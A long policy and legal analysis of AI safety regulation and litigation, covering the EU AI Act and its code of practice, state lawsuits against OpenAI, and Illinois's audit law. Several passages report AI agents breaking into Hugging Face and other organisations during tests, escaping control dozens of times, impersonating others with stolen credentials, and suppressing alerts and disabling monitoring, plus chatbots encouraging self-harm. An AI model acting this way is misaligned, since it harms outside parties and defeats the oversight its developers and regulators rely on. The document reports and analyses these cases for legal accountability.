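The Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic duties. Providers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training.

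Providers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, although Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that a provider can contest this. The threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and there is no minimum revenue.

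Under Article 55, providers of these models must also

- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but for models put on the market before that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the code adds

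Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that independent experts drafted the code. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter fills in much of the detail that an instruction to "mitigate systemic risks" leaves open.

In its framework, a signatory must define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and describe the safeguards for each. It must send the full framework and any later changes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting them.

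For each model, the company must give the AI Office a model report explaining how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

Independent evaluators must also test the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and one for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

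The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) mentions a commitment to publish a summary of the framework, but the code requires publication only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

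### How a signature gains legal weight

Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the code creates no legal obligations of its own. Its legal effect comes from the Act, which lets providers rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties.

Suppose a signatory releases a powerful model without any outside evaluation and neither exemption applies. The AI Office cannot fine the company simply for breaking the code, but it can ask how the company met its duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model. The company accepted outside evaluation as part of meeting that duty when it signed the code, so it will struggle to argue that none was needed. If the Commission fines the company, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

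Following the code is not a complete defence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to extend the code to the whole industry through an implementing act, so signing remains voluntary.

By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice*.

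As with the code on AI-generated content, a company that refuses to sign has the same duties and faces the same fines as signatories, but must show in its own way that it complies. Meta also gave up the "reduced administrative burden" that the Commission promised signatories, as Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In return, Meta can defend a different approach without contradicting a commitment it signed.

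### The AI Office's powers

The July 2026 amendment changed parts of Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but kept the dates for general-purpose models. The European Commission confirms on its AI Act help site that its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions. If those are not enough, it has four formal powers.

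| Power | What the AI Office can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | Requests since August 24 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts, and demand access to it | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
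| Fines (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

A company that ignores the first request for information can expect a second, and then a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can order the provider to reduce that risk if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern.

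At that point, the provider can offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. This is the Act's most direct way of turning a safety promise into a duty. The July amendment added a similar procedure for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model. A company that breaks a binding commitment about such a system can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

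The maximum fine is large enough to matter. A company that earned $17 billion every quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, could owe

4 × $17 billion × 3% = $2.04 billion,

or about 2,000 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so for a company growing this quickly it will be well behind current revenue.

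Losing the European market could cost more than the fine. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

### The first investigations

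The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked some leading developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

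The office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

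On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act does not cover what happened. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but this is a weak argument for companies that develop models to sell. The exemption for testing before a model goes on the market would help them more if the models involved were unreleased. That exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but the drafters had planned trials in mind, and it is unclear whether the phrase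 includes a test that accidentally extends beyond its intended environment. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The answer also affects how much force the code has. Signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but the code cannot extend the Act's scope. If the courts decide that the Act does not cover internal tests, signatories' promises about those tests will again be only assurances.

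### When a rival drops its safeguards

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" in this situation. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 had a similar footnote about rivals.

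Under these "marginal-risk" clauses, the company that wants to drop an expensive safeguard also decides whether the conditions are met.

The AI Office discussed such clauses with the code's signatories on July 17, 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Office thinks a company could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards.

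Suppose a developer's framework requires a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and a rival releases an equally capable model without one. If the developer were the only judge, it could remove the filter immediately. Under the AI Office's reading, it would first have to explain why the situation was exceptional. A rival's launch alone would be difficult to present as exceptional, because such launches are common.

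They would also need evidence about the rival's model and about the effect of removing their own filter. If the rival's model created a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and removing the filter added 0.1 percentage points, the added risk would be a tenth of the rival's. But it would still be twice the limit if the developer's framework treated anything above 0.05% as unacceptable. Nobody can measure these probabilities so precisely, which makes the evidence harder to produce and the clause harder to use.

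OpenAI's conditions already resemble the AI Office's. The main difference is that an outside body can now ask whether the company has met them and demand the records. Moving the clause into a separate voluntary policy would not help the company much, because Article 55 covers what a company does about a risk as well as what it has written down.

The AI Office's view is not law. The office gave it at a meeting, and the published accounts do not define "exceptional" or specify the procedure. A company could challenge the view before the EU's Court of Justice, but it would first have to defend its decision to an authority that can order the model off the market.

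### Did the companies write their own test?

Companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the code. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), but model providers also had their own workshops. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that feedback from the workshops, a survey and working groups led to "substantial changes". When Google signed, it said the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. Companies also had leverage because a voluntary code would be of little use to regulators if no major developer signed it.

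None of this shows which requirements the companies weakened. The drafters needed the companies' technical knowledge, and Meta still found the result too strict. The better answer to the objection is that the code does not replace the Act, so even if the companies obtained a requirement that is too weak, the AI Office can still find that a signatory failed to control a serious risk. It may be reluctant to do so, since a company that followed the code fully would have a sympathetic case.

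The companies' control over the evidence is a bigger problem than their influence on the code's wording. Companies choose their own risk thresholds, run most of the tests and write the reports. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, civil society groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

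That would take more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter. The report found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

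## OpenAI's safety promises before courts and attorneys general

SB 53 and the EU AI Act were written with AI developers in mind. The main lawsuits over OpenAI's safety promises rely instead on much older rules about charities, deceptive business practices and public nuisances. These rules don't require a safety framework or incident reports, but they let a court compare what a company said with what it did.

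### A founding promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) recounts how this changed. In 2019 the nonprofit launched a company whose investors could earn up to a hundred times their money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing that cap, and half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the removal. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap and made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

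Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, sued OpenAI in 2024. His main claim at trial was breach of charitable trust, which required him to show that he had donated for a definite charitable purpose and that OpenAI had abandoned it. He also claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI responded that Musk had known about plans for a for-profit company, had wanted to control it himself, and now ran a competitor.

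The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read to the jury from a diary he kept in 2017, when the founders were discussing how to raise money. He wrote in one entry that they "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit", and in another that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit".

In May the jury reportedly found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The restructuring therefore stood, and the case did not settle whether the founding promise had ever bound OpenAI.

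Musk was also an unusual plaintiff, since donors usually have to leave enforcement of a charity's purpose to the state attorney general. He had tried to bring California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, into his case, but MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, partly because the Constitution limits suits against states in federal court. Bonta dealt with OpenAI directly instead.

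### What OpenAI promised California in 2025

OpenAI needed to move a charity's assets into a new structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI gave up a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In October Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company and did not oppose the restructuring. Its main commitments on safety were these:

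- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board oversees the company's safety practices. It can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
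- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, though the chair can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- The company must take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its structure.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes OpenAI's agreement with California as binding. Bonta can enforce it, and Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments. Users and employees are not parties to the California agreement. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the advocacy coalition EyesOnOpenAI has had to petition Bonta repeatedly, most recently over a contract with the chip company Cerebras. The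 coalition considers the contract further evidence that OpenAI has abandoned its charitable mission.

Unlike Anthropic, which could drop its promise to pause on its own, OpenAI cannot rewrite these commitments alone. But some of them are hard to check. Board membership is visible to outsiders, but only the directors know whether they thought about shareholders when they approved a risky test. A duty to "take measures" for teenagers is so vague that almost any parental control might satisfy it.

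The committee's strongest power, blocking releases, would have come too late to prevent the first major incident. OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee could have questioned the testing arrangements under its general oversight role, but only if it had known about their weaknesses.

### When a safety claim counts as deceptive

Deception law covers a much wider range of statements than the 2025 agreement. A company must not mislead reasonable consumers, and it must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. An untested claim can therefore be unlawful even if nobody has proved it false.

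The usual test for vagueness is whether evidence could show the statement to be wrong. "Safety is core to our mission" would probably fail as the sole basis for a lawsuit, because evidence can't settle what counts as core. "We run these tests in an environment with no internet access" is a factual claim that an investigator can check. "Robust monitoring" falls between the two. A court would look at what else the company said, and a detailed description of the monitoring could make the phrase specific enough to check.

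Three FTC cases show how this works for AI products.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC treated the slogan and the company's other advertising, taken together, as a claim that the service could replace a human lawyer. According to the agency, DoNotPay had never tested whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's. The company settled for $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

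Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool made up specific details that users had not supplied, letting people post false reviews in large numbers. The commission voted 3–2 for an order banning Rytr from offering any review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

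The withdrawal has limited relevance to safety promises because the FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people a tool for deception, not of lying about its own product. The new leadership also finalised the order against DoNotPay, which concerned that company's own claims, and brought the Workado case.

The Rytr case shows that an enforcement order can be fragile. FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, but the agency changed its mind and withdrew this one after about a year, although no court had found fault with it. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. The company faces fines of more than $50,000 per violation if it later breaks the order, but not once the order has been withdrawn.

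### Florida's complaint

State attorneys general do not need to wait for the FTC. On June 1, 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the complaint has ten counts:

| Legal claim | Counts |
|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | 4 |
| Negligence | 2 |
| Product liability | 2 |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 |
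| Public nuisance | 1 |

Florida also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of personally directing the company's safety policies and choosing which ChatGPT features to release. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, a court order and the surrender of profits.

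In its deception case, Florida compares OpenAI's marketing with ChatGPT's behaviour. The company told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and ran advertisements showing people using it to manage a 2,000-acre farm or their health. Altman had promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state alleges that the advertisements never mentioned that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped users who were planning murders. In the complaint, the state also cites OpenAI's mission statement as a safety claim made to attract customers.

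The defence that worked for OpenAI in the Walters case does not answer the allegation about advertisements. The reader in Walters had seen several error notices before ChatGPT generated the false accusation. Someone deciding whether to subscribe may see only the advertisement, and the FTC's approach to fine print suggests that a notice inside the product would not necessarily correct the impression the advertisement gave.

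Other parts of the complaint are weaker. Much of the research it cites covers AI chatbots in general rather than ChatGPT specifically, including a finding that AI assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. OpenAI could probably argue that nobody would take the phrase about Ph.D.-level experts literally, though that defence did not protect DoNotPay's slogan from the FTC. Florida also says the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, but acknowledges that OpenAI introduced some parental controls in September 2025. A court would have to decide whether calling the product safe for teenagers was misleading when those controls were optional.

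### The other states

Less than two weeks after Florida sued, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, without waiting for the coalition's findings. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and lists a suit by British Columbia and dozens of private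 ones. Texas has also sued.

OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were "industry-leading" and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a version it had introduced in August. It also objected to policies aimed at "just one company", an argument it later repeated in California.

The states had reason to think such suits could succeed. The same report says that consumer protection claims had already won $942 million from Meta, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But Meta's dispute with the states had begun in 2023 and involved dozens of them. No court appears to have decided any of the states' claims against OpenAI by early December 2026.

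### From a letter to a lawsuit in California

After the Hugging Face attack in July, the states raised a different kind of complaint. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control.

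The letter had no direct legal force, but it put OpenAI on notice. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks sanctions in a later case. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed it.

California Attorney General Bonta announced his own investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco.

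The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it

- monitored its models robustly;
- tested them in secure environments that could keep them from causing damage outside;
- ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.

California alleges that these statements were misleading. It says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

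The allegation about oversight is probably the easiest to prove. If OpenAI promised constant oversight of these tests and took days to notice an attack by hundreds of agents, the two are hard to reconcile. The claim about secure environments is easier to dispute, because OpenAI could say it reasonably believed the environment was secure until the models found an unknown flaw in it. That defence weakens with each earlier escape the state can prove, so the dates of the 80 incidents matter a great deal.

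OpenAI disclosed the number to the attorney general's office, but the state says the company refused to provide detailed information about the full set of incidents. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, even an attorney general with subpoena power had trouble getting the records. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

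### Customers, bystanders and the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived. It does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on the statement.

OpenAI may argue that its descriptions of internal testing were not advertising. Nike made a similar argument after an activist accused it of lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech if the company makes them to a commercial audience to promote sales. States can punish false commercial speech much more freely than false statements in a political debate.

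The state will still have to explain why the statements mattered to OpenAI's customers. A parent choosing a chatbot cares whether it is safe for a child but may not care how the company isolates unreleased models. A business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its own systems has much more reason to care about that isolation.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, identifies another theory of deception. California alleges that the agents themselves committed fraud when they impersonated others and used stolen or falsified credentials. Under this theory, OpenAI is responsible for its agents' deception, much as Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's answers. But Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to talk to customers, whereas OpenAI never meant its agents to deal with Hugging Face.

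### A public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition or activity that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. California's Civil Code includes interference with the free use of property in its definition of a nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents interfered in this way by breaking into other people's systems, and that the company's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

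This claim does not depend on any statement by OpenAI. As Vinyas notes, it treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims, while the other states' suits mostly focus on ChatGPT's users. Deception law would not help Hugging Face much, because the company was harmed by an attack, not by a misleading blog post.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. California's claim against OpenAI may fit traditional nuisance law more easily than either of these, because it concerns something OpenAI did on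 its own premises that escaped and harmed others, which is closer to pollution from a factory than to the sale of a product.

The state must also show that the interference was substantial. OpenAI can point out that the known damage was limited. California answers that the next incident could affect power grids, hospitals or banks, but a court may hesitate to treat a possible future harm as an existing nuisance.

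### What California wants

The state has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop practices the state considers unfair and to fix whatever makes its testing dangerous. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained from those practices, surrender the profits and pay civil penalties. Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties and equitable relief, meaning orders to act, stop or give something back.

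The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. As with California's other AI laws, the total depends on how the court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe at most

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If the court instead counted every Californian who received a misleading safety claim, and there were a million of them, a single defendant could owe $2.5 billion. The larger figure is plausible, since in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

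Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI more than paying the penalties, but the state would have to link particular profits to the unlawful conduct. OpenAI earns its money from finished models, and it is hard to say how much of that revenue depends on having tested them without adequate safeguards.

The court order could matter most because it would apply to future tests, and a company that disobeys it can face contempt proceedings. Vinyas calls California's request "somewhat underspecified", while other states have asked for specific measures, such as mandatory incident disclosure or a halt to new evaluations until outsiders have verified the safeguards. An order simply to test safely would be nearly as hard to enforce as the assurances it replaced. A commenter on Vinyas's summary doubts that the case will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary order before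 trial.

### Why not SB 53?

California's suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint's title cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provision, and Vinyas's list of the claims does not mention SB 53 either.

The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks. But a case under SB 53 would probably have to resolve the February dispute over what OpenAI's framework required. The state also could not rely on the statute's reporting duty, because it had already taken the position that the attack, which injured nobody, did not have to be reported.

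The older law offers more remedies than SB 53's capped fine and covers any misleading statement likely to matter to the public, wherever the company made it. But nobody knows in advance what it requires of an AI developer. SB 53 identifies documents a company must publish, while the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfairness only in general terms.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California appeared to be singling the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He added that since the Hugging Face hack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

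The first part is true. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all acknowledged that their models entered outside systems during tests. This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry and therefore not unfair. It helps little against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own precautions. It may even hurt the company, because a problem that every major developer had identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

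OpenAI's improvements since July are more relevant because a judge who believes the danger has passed has less reason to order changes, though they do not excuse an earlier false statement. California disputes that the danger has passed. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state also cites research OpenAI published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

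### A suit built on the companies' own warnings

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in the same court. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the lawsuit as an attempt to halt further AI development. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cited under its first plaintiff, Irreplaceable Education Fund, seeks an injunction under the same law Bonta used.

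California says OpenAI made its testing sound safer than it was, whereas the advocacy groups say the companies' leaders have been frank about the danger and have carried on anyway. The groups quote Altman's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly".

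These quotations are useful evidence that the leaders knew about the risk, but much weaker evidence that a particular business practice is unlawful now. Altman wrote his sentence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei's estimate covers the future of AI as a whole, including what other companies and governments do with it, so it doesn't measure the risk from Anthropic's next model.

The groups also face two obstacles that Bonta does not. First, since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the practice, as the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Second, California judges can decline to issue orders that would require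 them to make complex policy for a whole industry. An order to stop the development of frontier AI would be an extreme example. A court could much more easily write and supervise an order against a specific kind of test.

### Will companies say less?

Together, the two November suits give companies a reason to say less about safety. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to call its testing safe, which may prompt a deception claim, or its technology dangerous, which plaintiffs may quote as an admission.

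Nike reacted this way after the California Supreme Court ruled against it in 2002. It withheld its annual report on corporate responsibility and cut back its public statements on social issues, so the public lost information about its factories, some of it presumably accurate. But Nike settled the case for $1.5 million in 2003, and in 2005 it published a new report that listed the factories making its products.

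AI developers have similar information to withhold. Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself, including its count of 80 incidents and its report on disabled monitoring. Critics in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also relied on the company's system card. A developer that investigated and published less would have given its opponents less evidence to use.

The objection is weakest for false assurances. If OpenAI did not have constant oversight of its tests and stopped claiming that it did, the public would lose nothing of value, and customers might notice the missing claim and ask why. The objection is stronger for accurate statements that a company cannot easily prove, because a cautious lawyer will delete those too. It is strongest for warnings, because the advocacy groups' theory would penalise a chief executive for admitting a risk that a less honest competitor denies.

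Courts can reduce the problem by treating a warning as evidence of what the company knew, not as a wrong in itself. They can also give a company credit for promptly correcting a false statement. SB 53's ban on false statements has a good-faith exception, but California's Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent.

A more reliable solution is for legislators to require the important disclosures, because a company cannot respond to a lawsuit by withholding a report that the law requires. But SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, and the state learned of OpenAI's other losses of control only after it began asking questions. As long as developers can lawfully keep such incidents secret, punishing misleading statements will give them some reason to say nothing.

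## Outside audits of developers' safety claims

California says it subpoenaed OpenAI's testing records and received little that was not already public. An independent audit gives an outsider regular access to such records before anyone has a reason to sue. The auditor checks a company's promises against its test logs, internal reports and staff interviews, then reports whether the company kept those promises. This makes a breach much more likely to be discovered, but it doesn't increase the penalty.

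### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that the bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, with AI companies' support. Most of the Act follows SB 53, including its definition of a large frontier developer. The main addition is a yearly outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had tried and failed to get this requirement in California and New York.

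| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a report on each new model, report incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an auditor every year | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later |

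The Act's framework and audit duties both start in 2028, though short summaries often mention the later date only for the audit. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, gives the date for both. The framework delay matters little to a company that already needs a framework in California. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well after January 2028.

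The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that sells the developer other services could also audit it. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

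The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and can forbid copying or note-taking.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving this report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

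Even when the state attorney general asks for the report, the Act guarantees access only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full version while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward, so an investigator might later obtain it through a subpoena or a lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to skipping the audit and to breaking the framework. A company as large as Anthropic could afford to refuse the audit every year and pay the penalties, though it would have to explain the refusal to its customers. An auditor's finding that a developer broke its framework does not automatically lead to a fine, but lawyers in California could use the published finding as evidence if the company follows the same framework there.

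The Act also partly protects its audit requirement from weaker federal rules. A developer may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois one only if the state has designated that standard, and the state can designate only standards that require comparable independent audits.

### Questions a compliance auditor can leave out

The audit covers one section of the Act, on the company's framework, model reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations generally. An auditor would still check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

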